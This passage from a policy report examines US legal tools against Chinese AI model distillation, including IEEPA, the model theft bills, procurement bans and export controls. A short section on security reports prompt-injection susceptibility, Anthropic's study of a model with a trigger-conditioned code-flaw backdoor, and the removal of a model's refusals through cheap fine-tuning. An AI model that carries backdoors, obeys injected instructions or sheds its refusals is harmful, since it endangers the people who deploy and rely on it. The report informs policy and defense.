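IEEPA also contains an exemption that could protect downloads regardless of who owns the weights. Congress added it in 1988, after customs officers had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate "directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials, in any format and whether or not the trade is commercial. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds. The exemption excludes some exports controlled under other laws, but it has no matching exception for imports.

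The argument for exempting published weights starts from that text. A weights file is a finished digital work that anyone can download, and the text's list of examples is open-ended. The EAR already treat published weights as published technology. An American who downloads K3 is importing it, so the exception for controlled exports does not apply.

Two court decisions from 2020 support this side. President Trump had used IEEPA to restrict the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and the government argued that it was only regulating business services such as hosting. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions. They found that cutting off those services would probably regulate the users' videos indirectly. By the same reasoning, an order forbidding Americans to host K3 might indirectly regulate the import of K3.

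The opposing argument is that weights are more like a machine part than a book. Apart from the storage media, all the statute's examples are things that people read, look at or listen to. People download weights to run them on a computer, not to read billions of numbers. A judge could decide that Congress wanted to protect the exchange of ideas and was not thinking of industrial software. The TikTok cases concerned users' videos, which are plainly expressive.

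OFAC has also long interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its rules protect only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, which excludes work done to order. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted that interpretation when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, an American chemical engineer who had supplied software and advice to Iranian companies. But the limit counts more against an API than against an open-weight model, because a model writes its answers after the customer asks for them, while the weights of K3 existed before anyone downloaded them. Courts have also had less reason to follow OFAC's interpretation since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means.

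The case for the exemption seems stronger for downloading and running a published model, though no court has decided the question. It is weak for paid API access, custom training and support. Blocking Moonshot would therefore reduce its income from Americans but leave them free to use its best-known product. Congress could remove the exemption for weights by passing a separate law, like the 2024 law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or see it banned, but a court would then have to consider the First Amendment.

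### Whether to escalate, and what it could cost

Just Security proposes that the government first add a laboratory to the Entity List, then try narrower measures under IEEPA, and block the laboratory only if its campaigns continue. The government could then act against the proxy operators that supplied the accounts. At each stage, the laboratory could avoid the next one by stopping its campaigns, giving up its false accounts and making commitments that the United States could verify.

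This depends on the president being free not to impose sanctions. Just Security argues that a sanction the president "may" impose is better for bargaining than one the law makes automatic, because the president can delay it, attach conditions or trade it away. IEEPA gives the president this discretion. The gradual approach would also give Treasury time to write general licences for American companies that use the models.

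Verification is the weak part of the plan. A developer can see that suspicious accounts have disappeared, but it can't tell whether the company behind them has stopped or found a better reseller. If the US government can't tell either, it will have trouble knowing when to lift the sanctions, and the company will have little reason to stop.

Critics can also argue that sanctions would hurt the wrong people. DeepSeek and Moonshot do much of their business in China and publish their weights, so freezing their American assets might achieve little, while American customers would have to rewrite their software. Public evidence of how much each company gained from distillation is also limited.

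Washington has the most reason to avoid sanctioning the companies that sanctions could damage most. Alibaba, for example, would be easier to hurt because its shares trade in New York, many American funds own them, and it sells goods and cloud services around the world in dollars. Blocking it would be a severe punishment for the conduct that Anthropic alleges, but would also cause losses for American investors and would probably end any trade truce.

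China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions on a venture firm and a one-shareholder start-up "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". Three weeks later, the two governments nevertheless extended the suspension of some of their export restrictions until January 2027. Beijing was evidently willing to keep talking after this smaller step, but it might be less patient over sanctions on a company like DeepSeek, which many Chinese people regard as a national success. It could respond by restricting rare earths.

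Treasury could take less risk by first sanctioning the resellers that run networks of false accounts. New resellers would appear, since they are easier to replace than a laboratory, but blocking them would not disrupt American products built on Chinese models. It would also penalize the fraud, which is easier to prove than a laboratory's use of the outputs for training.

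## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The US government can probably already blacklist or sanction a company for distillation, but no law requires it to find out who is responsible and decide what to do about them. H.R. 8283, a House bill, would require both. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0. It had not become law by early December.

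### What counts as an attack

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls unauthorised distillation a "model extraction attack". The attacker must extract the capabilities of an American-owned closed-weight model without authorisation, to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The attacker must also do at least one of the following:

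- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

Under the Act, training that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission is not an attack. The Act sets no minimum number of prompts and does not require the government to show any harm.

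The bill lets the government infer the purpose from the circumstances. It lists four: the volume, pattern or timing of the queries; a concentration on particular skills; coordinated use of several accounts; and a match with another model's development timeline. The first three resemble the signs Anthropic says it used to find distillers. The fourth is weak evidence by itself, because an AI company is nearly always developing some model.

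Despite its title, the bill may not cover the theft of weights, because the definition refers to "querying" and a hacker can copy a weights file from a server without querying the model. However, Huizenga says the bill addresses the copying of weights and architectures, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*.

The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", which are foreign entities that knowingly and intentionally supply accounts to users whom a developer's location restrictions would otherwise block. Under an exception for internet-freedom tools, a company that disguises its users' locations to help people in China reach the open internet is not a provider "on the basis of this activity alone", but it could become one by also selling accounts for American models.

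### From the assessment to sanctions

| Days after the bill becomes law | What the government must have done |
|---|---|
| 180 | Completed an assessment of who has carried out attacks or supplied accounts |
| 210 | Reported to Congress, published advice on defences and voted on Entity List additions |

The assessment would also identify government agencies in China, Russia and other countries of concern that had helped the attackers, and estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years. AI companies could choose whether to take part. After the first report, Congress would receive annual updates for three years.

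The government would also have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Being on the list would not restrict anyone's trade. The president could choose to block an attacker's property under IEEPA.

The required Entity List vote covers only entities found in the routine assessments of new attacks, which follow a first assessment of past attacks. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 and officials used all the time allowed, they would finish the first assessment on 29 June 2027 and have to vote by 29 July. The vote would then cover only attacks from the 30 days between those dates. The bill sets no deadline for later votes.

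Alibaba's alleged campaign ended on 5 June 2026, so under this timetable the committee would not have to vote on it. The campaign might also be too old for the public list. The president could still impose sanctions over it, and the committee could list Alibaba under its existing powers.

The bill also requires the committee to decide whether a company should go on the Entity List, but it does not require BIS to publish the decision. The DeepSeek listing reportedly stalled at the publication stage.

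### What the House committee changed

Under the bill as introduced, the State Department would have run the first assessment and kept the public list, while Commerce would have reported to Congress and carried out later assessments. Huizenga's amendment, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted by voice vote, gave all of these duties to Commerce. According to IAPS, the amendment's only other change was to delete one reference to the secretary of state without replacing it.

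The amendment therefore did not widen the Entity List vote. It also did not change the definition of an "entity of concern", which determines whom the government can name and sanction. The definition includes foreigners based in China or Russia, those with an ultimate parent there, and those acting under the direction of such companies. Commerce can add other countries from Country Group D:5. The definition also includes any foreigner, anywhere, who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack.

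The bill's text applies to attackers in every foreign country. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a draft as directed at entities in China and Russia, which is a fair account of the sponsors' aim.

### Testing the definitions

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai buys thousands of accounts from a reseller in Singapore, uses them to collect answers to coding problems and trains its own model on the answers. It has used false credentials, evaded geographic restrictions and broken the terms of service. Any one of these would meet the definition. The sponsors had this case in mind, and the definition clearly covers it.

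The reseller is harder to sanction. It is a fraudulent account network provider if it knew what it was doing, but the bill allows sanctions only against entities of concern. A reseller with Singaporean owners has no Chinese parent, and selling accounts is different from extracting a model's capabilities, so the government would have to argue that the reseller acted under its Chinese customer's direction. The committee could still vote to add the reseller to the Entity List, because that vote is not limited to entities of concern. The public list would omit the reseller because it covers only those who conducted or directed attacks.

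Suppose a start-up in Paris opens one account in its own name, pays its bills and uses 20,000 answers to train a customer service model, which the developer's terms forbid. The start-up has carried out a model extraction attack and so become an entity of concern, even though it has deceived nobody and has no connection to China. If the assessment identified it, Commerce would have to put it on the public list, and the president could freeze its American assets. An American start-up that did the same would face none of this, because the bill applies only to foreigners.

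Officials are unlikely to pursue the Paris start-up, but the bill has no test that would exclude it. Deleting the clause about attackers everywhere would exclude the start-up while still covering the Shanghai laboratory and anyone working under its direction.

An academic in Toronto who sends a model 100,000 prompts to measure bias has not committed an attack, because they are not training another model. But the volume and regularity of the prompts can look like distillation, particularly if the researcher opened several accounts to get around usage limits. If the researcher also trains a small model on the answers to predict where the larger one fails, the project could meet the definition of an attack. The act has no exception for research that the developer has not approved.

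### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that a breach of private contract terms can lead to federal sanctions. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, would instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. The bill would then still cover the Shanghai laboratory but not the Paris start-up. It would also not cover a Chinese company that distilled a model through an account obtained and used without fraud, but developers can close such accounts themselves.

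Supporters reply that the bill already protects legitimate work. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) emphasises that the bill separates authorised distillation from attacks. The contract test is also narrower than some critics imply, because breaking a general rule, such as a ban on sending spam, would not meet it. But neither point helps researchers whose work the developer has refused to authorise. Maldonado's proposal to protect academic research, security testing and open-source development by law would address that problem more directly.

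The bill also sets no standard of evidence for the public list and gives a company no procedure for contesting its inclusion. The government would probably rely heavily on information from American developers, which it could not publish without their permission. Maldonado warns that this could harm organisations named by mistake, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each entry, excluding classified sources.

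Just Security argues that the bill would improve on current practice because the assessment would apply one method to every case and show Congress how much each laboratory relied on distillation. But the bill sends the report to two congressional committees without requiring the government to release it. Maldonado's summaries would greatly strengthen the defence.

The bill does not directly require cloud companies, which worry about the work of complying, to check customers or report suspicious accounts, and it makes sharing information with Commerce voluntary. Their costs would come later, from screening for listed or blocked companies. Just Security proposes limiting these costs through carefully designed licences and wind-down periods.

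Other critics consider the bill too weak. IAPS points out that it does not clearly let Commerce share what it learns with other agencies, although the president would need that information to decide on sanctions. IAPS also proposes a clause that would treat everyone identified in the assessments as connected to significant trade secret theft, so that they could be sanctioned under the 2022 law on trade secrets without proof that answers sold to customers are secret. But without a narrower definition, the clause would also label the Paris start-up a participant in trade secret theft.

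### The Senate's stricter version

Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a companion bill on 5 August with one other Republican and two Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, copies much of the House text but makes the penalties mandatory.

| | H.R. 8283 after committee | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attackers outside China and Russia | Covered | Covered |
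| Breaking terms that forbid training | Counts as an attack | Counts as an attack |
| Entity List | Vote on attackers found after the first assessment | Commerce must add every attacker identified, including in the first assessment |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| Waiver | None needed | Allowed if the president certifies a national interest to Congress |

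The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions. This understates the bill, which says officials "shall" impose them.

The Senate version fixes some of the House bill's problems. It replaces "querying" with "extraction", which could cover a hacker who steals weights to build another model. The House bill also uses the term "US person" without defining it. The Senate version defines it to include anyone located in the United States, so a foreign student at an American university would fall outside the bill.

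But making the penalties mandatory while keeping the broad definition is risky. If the assessment identified the Paris start-up, Commerce would have to put it on the Entity List and the president would have to block its property, unless the president first sent Congress a written justification for a waiver.

Compulsory penalties also give up some of the bargaining power that Just Security sees in optional ones. The Senate's waiver preserves part of that power, although using the waiver would be politically harder than doing nothing. Supporters of the Senate approach can answer that they want to prevent inaction, and cite the delay over DeepSeek as an example. A compromise would be to make penalties compulsory only for large-scale fraud by companies from countries of concern.

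### Where the bills stand

The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 8283 as a separate bill. In June Huizenga tried to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, H.R. 8800, with an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House Rules Committee limited which amendments could reach the floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists one from Huizenga, but it concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and the United Kingdom. The House passed the defence bill that summer, according to ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The bill almost certainly did not include the model theft provisions.

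The Senate's defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), does not appear to contain them either. It left committee on 15 June, seven weeks before Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act. In July senior senators put three technology bills, including one on chip exports, into a package of amendments, but Democrats blocked the start of debate because of the Iran war and the defence bill's cost, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version the House had passed with the Senate committee's.

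The Senate referred the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee on 5 August, the last action it lists for the bill. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is a sponsor, which should help if there is time to consider it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have introduced a separate bill to help AI companies work together against espionage and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, July 2026). H.R. 8283 does not address such cooperation among competitors.

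Congressional leaders often add other bills to the final defence compromise, so the model theft provisions could still pass that way. If they do not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

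## Keeping Chinese models out of the United States

The bills on model theft would punish companies for copying American models. Other measures would keep Chinese models out of government offices, defence contracts or the whole US market, and most of them apply whether or not the developer copied anything. Some bans on government use are already in force. The wider measures either are proposals or depend on powers that the government does not appear to have used against an AI model.

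Americans can use a Chinese model through an app, through an API or by downloading its weights. DeepSeek's app and API send users' questions to a company in China. But a business that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers sends DeepSeek nothing, so banning that use would do little to protect data, although the model could still have security flaws.

### Bans on government devices

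Agencies began banning DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after R1 made its app popular. The US Navy told its personnel not to use the company's AI, and NASA blocked it on agency devices. Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January, New York and Virginia did the same in February, and bureaus of the Commerce Department followed in March.

These bans needed no new law, because an employer can decide what its staff install on its phones and computers. They were mainly meant to stop officials from pasting sensitive documents into an app whose owner must obey Chinese law. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that the Defense Department and other agencies now ban Chinese models from government systems. Some state attorneys general want Congress to ban the models from all government devices, as it did with TikTok.

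### What the 2026 defence act banned

Congress wrote a narrower ban into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* treats DeepSeek differently from other Chinese developers. The section gave the secretary of defense 30 days to require that all AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, be removed from the department's systems. The ban also covers AI from companies that High-Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a defence contract.

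For other Chinese developers, the secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance to remove AI that the secretary judged a risk to national security. The guidance can cover any AI company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and companies on certain US government lists. If the secretary issues it, contractors must also stop using that AI.

The enacted text of section 1532 automatically bans only AI linked to DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Summaries of the act often describe the ban as broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and Legis1 both describe it as covering systems from all four countries.

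The secretary can waive the bans case by case for research, national security testing, military operations or mission-critical work. The testing waiver matters because analysts have to run Chinese models to learn what the models can do. Section 6604 separately directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

### Proposals for a wider government ban

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend the ban to federal agencies generally. The government would keep a public list of AI models from foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). Agencies could not buy or use the listed models without an exemption, which MeriTalk says would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

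The bill does not appear to have become law, since two House committee chairmen were still recommending a federal ban in November 2026. Another House bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), dates from October.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would tighten the rules at the Pentagon. In the text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), Section 1651 would make guidance on other risky developers compulsory by changing "consider issuing" to "issue". Contractors would have 90 days from the guidance to stop using the AI concerned.

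The section would also extend the automatic ban to more developers, including Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent. The 90-day period applies only to bans that follow from guidance. The deadline for the automatic ban passed in January 2026, so a contractor using a newly named company's model could be in breach as soon as the bill became law.

The Senate bill also addresses propaganda without banning any model. Section 1650 would make AI vendors cite the sources behind their systems' answers to the Pentagon and flag any sources that a foreign adversary controls. It would apply equally to American models, which can also repeat foreign propaganda.

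### A Pentagon contractor with a Chinese base model

Suppose a software company in Virginia downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tunes it on aircraft repair manuals and sells the Pentagon a program that helps mechanics diagnose faults. The program runs on the Pentagon's own servers, so Alibaba receives no data or money.

Section 1532 does not automatically forbid this, because Alibaba is not DeepSeek or High-Flyer. The company selling the program has to check whether the secretary has issued guidance covering Qwen and whether its contract contains a stricter term. If neither applies, it can make the sale.

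The answer would probably be different if the company had started from a DeepSeek model. It could argue that it had developed the fine-tuned version itself, and that the act covers only AI "developed by" DeepSeek. The act also covers "successor" AI. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) considers the reach of that term uncertain, but in context it seems to mean DeepSeek's own later models. Even so, relying on the argument would be unwise, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's abilities in place and the company would still be using DeepSeek's work to perform the contract.

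The ban's reach is clearer in the reverse case, when a Chinese company modifies an American model. In 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama models that it had trained on answers from its R1 model. Meta made the original weights, but DeepSeek developed the new versions, so the ban covers them.

The company also has to know what its suppliers use. Two House committees found that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, had built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A contractor could therefore buy an American product without realising that it contained a Chinese model.

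Freshfields expects contractors, and even their suppliers, will have to certify that they comply. A false certificate could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. The law covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, so a contractor cannot protect itself by never asking which model a product contains.

If section 1651 became law, Alibaba's models would fall under the automatic ban. Whether the Virginia company could keep its program would then depend on how the section applied to derivative models, which others build from a named developer's weights. The clauses naming the companies repeat the current "developed by" wording, which leaves room for the argument about fine-tuning. Expressly covering derivatives would end that argument but require contractors to trace a model through every earlier version.

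### Commerce's power over foreign technology

These procurement rules would not stop the Virginia company from selling the same program to an airline, but the Commerce Department has a broader power that could. In May 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA, the emergency powers law also used for most financial sanctions. The order lets the department forbid transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk and involve information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. The department lists China as a foreign adversary. A transaction can include importing, installing or using the technology.

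The Commerce Department can act against one company or write a rule for a type of product. In June 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and later that year Kaspersky had to stop sending updates to American customers. People could legally keep using copies they already had. In January 2025 the department issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software in internet-connected cars.

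How well this power would work against an AI model depends on how people receive it.

Like Kaspersky's software, DeepSeek's phone app comes from a foreign company that stays connected to the user's device. The department could ban American app stores from distributing it. The ban would address a clear data risk, but people could still reach the service through a web browser unless the department restricted that too.

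**A hosted API.** If Moonshot runs the service, the same reasoning applies to an American business that sends Moonshot its data. If an American cloud company runs Kimi K3 on its own machines, the order's wording could still cover it, because a Chinese company developed the software. But no data goes to Moonshot in that case, so the department would have to show a risk in the model itself.

The order's wording could also cover importing model weights by download and using them. The department would have trouble enforcing such a ban, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. The order also depends on IEEPA, whose exemption for informational materials may protect the download.

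One compromise could follow the car rule, which exempts most open-source software but covers versions that a company has modified for its own products and not shared. A similar rule for AI could let researchers download Qwen while restricting a private, fine-tuned copy in a power station. It is doubtful that weights would count as open source under the car rule itself, because it refers to human-readable source code.

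Tech Policy Press cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who suggests that a future executive order on Chinese models could use procurement law, this supply-chain power or IEEPA, or could apply only to critical infrastructure. An order limited to infrastructure would be easier to justify, because the department could point to specific damage a faulty or hostile model might cause.

### Exclusion orders and the problem of downloads

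American companies can also ask the government to stop unfair imports. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can issue an exclusion order, which requires customs officers to turn the goods away at the border. A company complaining about stolen trade secrets, unlike one complaining about patents, must show that the imports harm or threaten to harm an American industry. The commission must consider the public interest, including the effect on competition and consumers, and the president can overrule it.

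This power suits disputes over copying because it can apply even when the theft happened abroad. In *TianRui* (2011), a Chinese manufacturer hired employees from a company licensed to use an American firm's secret method of making railway wheels. The employees disclosed the method in China, and the manufacturer used it there. A federal appeals court let the commission exclude the wheels because they were entering the United States and competing with the American firm's products.

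The same court made the power much less useful for software four years later, in *ClearCorrect*. A company in Texas had sent scans of patients' teeth to an affiliate in Pakistan, which designed digital models of the teeth and sent the files back. The company then used the files to make dental aligners. The commission said it could act against the files, but the court held that the "articles" covered by Section 337 are material things, not electronic transmissions.

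Suppose Moonshot had stolen an American developer's weights and used them to build a new model. Under *TianRui*, the developer could complain to the commission even though the theft happened in China. But if Americans downloaded the new model, the commission could not exclude it, because under *ClearCorrect* a download is not an article. If a Chinese manufacturer instead shipped robots to California with the model installed, the commission could exclude the robots, which are articles.

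Distillation adds another difficulty because a model's answers are hard to call trade secrets. The developer could instead argue that using false accounts was an unfair act, but that basis for an exclusion order is much less tested.

Congress could amend section 337 to cover digital imports. Customs officers still could not stop a download, so the commission would have to send orders to American websites and cloud companies. Publishers and internet companies would probably resist, since a power over foreign AI files could also apply to foreign films, books and ordinary software.

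### Hawley's ban on AI imports

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest ban in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. It would also restrict AI exports to China and joint research with Chinese institutions. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it among bills that restrict developers.

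The bill covers technology and intellectual property, so it would not face the "articles" problem in the same way other measures do, and as a separate law it would not depend on IEEPA. But it does not distinguish between a phone app that sends data to Beijing and a university's copy of an open-weight model. A student who downloaded Qwen to compare how models handle grammar could be importing it illegally and could face penalties borrowed from export control law.

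The ban would also treat a Chinese laboratory that had never used an American model the same as one that had run thousands of fake accounts.

### What the House chairmen found

The chairmen of two House committees have given the most detailed public account of how American companies use Chinese models. They opened an investigation in April 2026 and published their findings on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

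The investigation focused on three companies:

| Company | How it used Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Ran customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | Approved 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model |

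Bot Mutiny notes that, in the parts of the findings it read, the chairmen did not accuse any of the three of breaking the law. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had not paid any Chinese developer. Airbnb also ran its models on American servers. The committees think running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

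The use of these models is hard to measure because free downloads leave no sales records. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for sharing open models. Fedasiuk cites a larger share, a majority of the world's AI workloads. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a company might download a model and never use it, or run a single copy millions of times.

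DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison with Huawei. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. That is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. Switching could become harder as companies build more products around particular models.

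Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also set a standard for tracing a model's origin and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. Such a list would help the Virginia contractor more than a ban alone, because the contractor would know what it was buying. The chairmen did not propose Hawley's nationwide import ban.

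### Which measures address distillation

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern | Likely effect on distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government device bans | In force at some agencies and states | Data reaching China | Very little |
| Section 1532 | Law | Security of military systems | Very little |
| Section 1651 | Proposal | Security of military systems | Could cost developers some sales |
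| Commerce's supply-chain power | Available | Data, sabotage and dependence | Indirect, through lost business |
| Exclusion orders | Available for physical goods | Unfair competition, including theft | Direct, if a developer can prove a trade secret and find an article to exclude |
| Hawley's bill | Proposal | Reliance on Chinese AI | Indirect, through lost business |

Most of these measures target models by where they come from, so a developer cannot escape them by ending its distillation. Exclusion orders are an exception, because they depend on what the developer did. A government that wanted to use market access to discourage distillation could likewise ban models only after finding that their developers had used fraud, and lift the ban when the fraud stopped. It would then have to check whether the fraudulent accounts were really gone, a problem that sanctions also face.

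A ban would also have little effect on a company's income from an open-weight model. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so forbidding Airbnb to use it would cost Airbnb money but barely reduce Alibaba's income in the short term. Alibaba might lose some influence, since developers who build on Qwen also improve the tools around it and may later buy Alibaba's services.

### Security and hidden behaviour

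The security case for a ban applies whether or not a model was distilled. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. An attacker might hide such an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads. This weakness can harm a company even if it runs the model on its own servers.

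A developer could also train a model to misbehave only under particular conditions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An ordinary test might never include the trigger, and anyone with access to the weights would see only billions of numbers.

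The evidence that Chinese developers have planted flaws in their models is much weaker than the evidence that it is possible. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This finding is a good reason to test code from these models, but it does not show that a developer planted the flaws, which could be an accidental effect of training the models to follow Chinese censorship rules.

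A ban on American use would barely affect the most alarming danger the chairmen identified. They report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the rate at which Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Criminals abroad would not obey an American ban, but unless it included an exception for research, it might prevent American security companies from studying the model that criminals were using against their customers.

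### Cost, competition and speech

Businesses use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, as the chairmen accept. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models, Bot Mutiny reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, according to Fedasiuk. Huang has a commercial interest in the use of open models, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that run them.

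The savings from using a Chinese model can be modest for a large company. Suppose each of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges uses 3,000 tokens and each of its 250,000 daily summaries uses 5,000, for a total of about 1.5 billion tokens a day. If an American model cost $5 more per million tokens, Airbnb would pay roughly $2.7 million more a year, which it could easily afford. A similar price difference might be decisive for a start-up whose main product is an AI model.

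A ban would also reduce competition. Customers who could no longer choose Kimi or Qwen might have to buy more from a few American companies with closed models, which would then have less reason to cut prices. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American strategy on open models gives companies a real alternative to expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that the findings show the risk if the United States doesn't compete seriously in low-cost open models.

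The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models "founded on American values", and Bessent repeated that support for open models when he threatened sanctions in July 2026. Banning Chinese open models would not strictly contradict that policy, because the administration could promote American ones instead. But many American developers would lose models they now build on before American replacements of the same quality were ready.

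A broad ban would also raise First Amendment questions. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, so procurement bans are fairly safe legally, but a ban on private citizens downloading a published file is harder to defend. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. But in 2025 it upheld the 2024 law on TikTok, relying on the government's concern about the data that TikTok collected. That reasoning would help the government defend a ban on DeepSeek's app, but would be much less help in defending a ban on weights that an American runs offline.

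A ban also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government could require a bank or power company to remove a model and could inspect its systems, but it has little chance of finding every copy on private computers or every product that contains a renamed version. The Kaspersky order avoided this problem by stopping sales and updates while letting existing users decide when to replace the software. That approach would work less well for a model, because a downloaded copy needs no updates from its developer to keep running.

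## Model weights in international and allied export controls

American export rules apply to American items around the world, but a developer in Paris or London must first obey its own country's law. Allied governments base much of that law on lists they negotiate together, none of which appears to name the weights of a general-purpose AI model.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, is the main forum for controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its members agree on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use items. They also exchange information on transfers, according to a statement from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the arrangement's work in 2025.

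The Wassenaar Arrangement is voluntary. Each government writes the control lists into its own law and decides licence applications itself. The arrangement's *Control Lists* notes that changes may take effect at different times in different countries.

Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists require consensus, so any member can block them. Members include Russia but not China. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls progress "effectively stalled". This slightly overstates the problem, because members still agreed on some changes in 2024 and 2025, but they could not agree on quantum technology and advanced chipmaking tools, which Western governments cared about most.

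### Whether any entry covers weights

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) could cover a weights file as either software or technology, but weights fit neither category well. Wassenaar defines software as programs, or sequences of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program uses. Technology means much the same as in the EAR, and is usually controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item. A model trained on secret data to design controlled engine parts might meet that test, but a general chatbot would not.

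The computer category mentions weights in its definition of "neural computers", which are devices whose hardware can adjust the weights of the connections between their components. The entry controls these machines and does not cover a file of weights that runs on ordinary chips.

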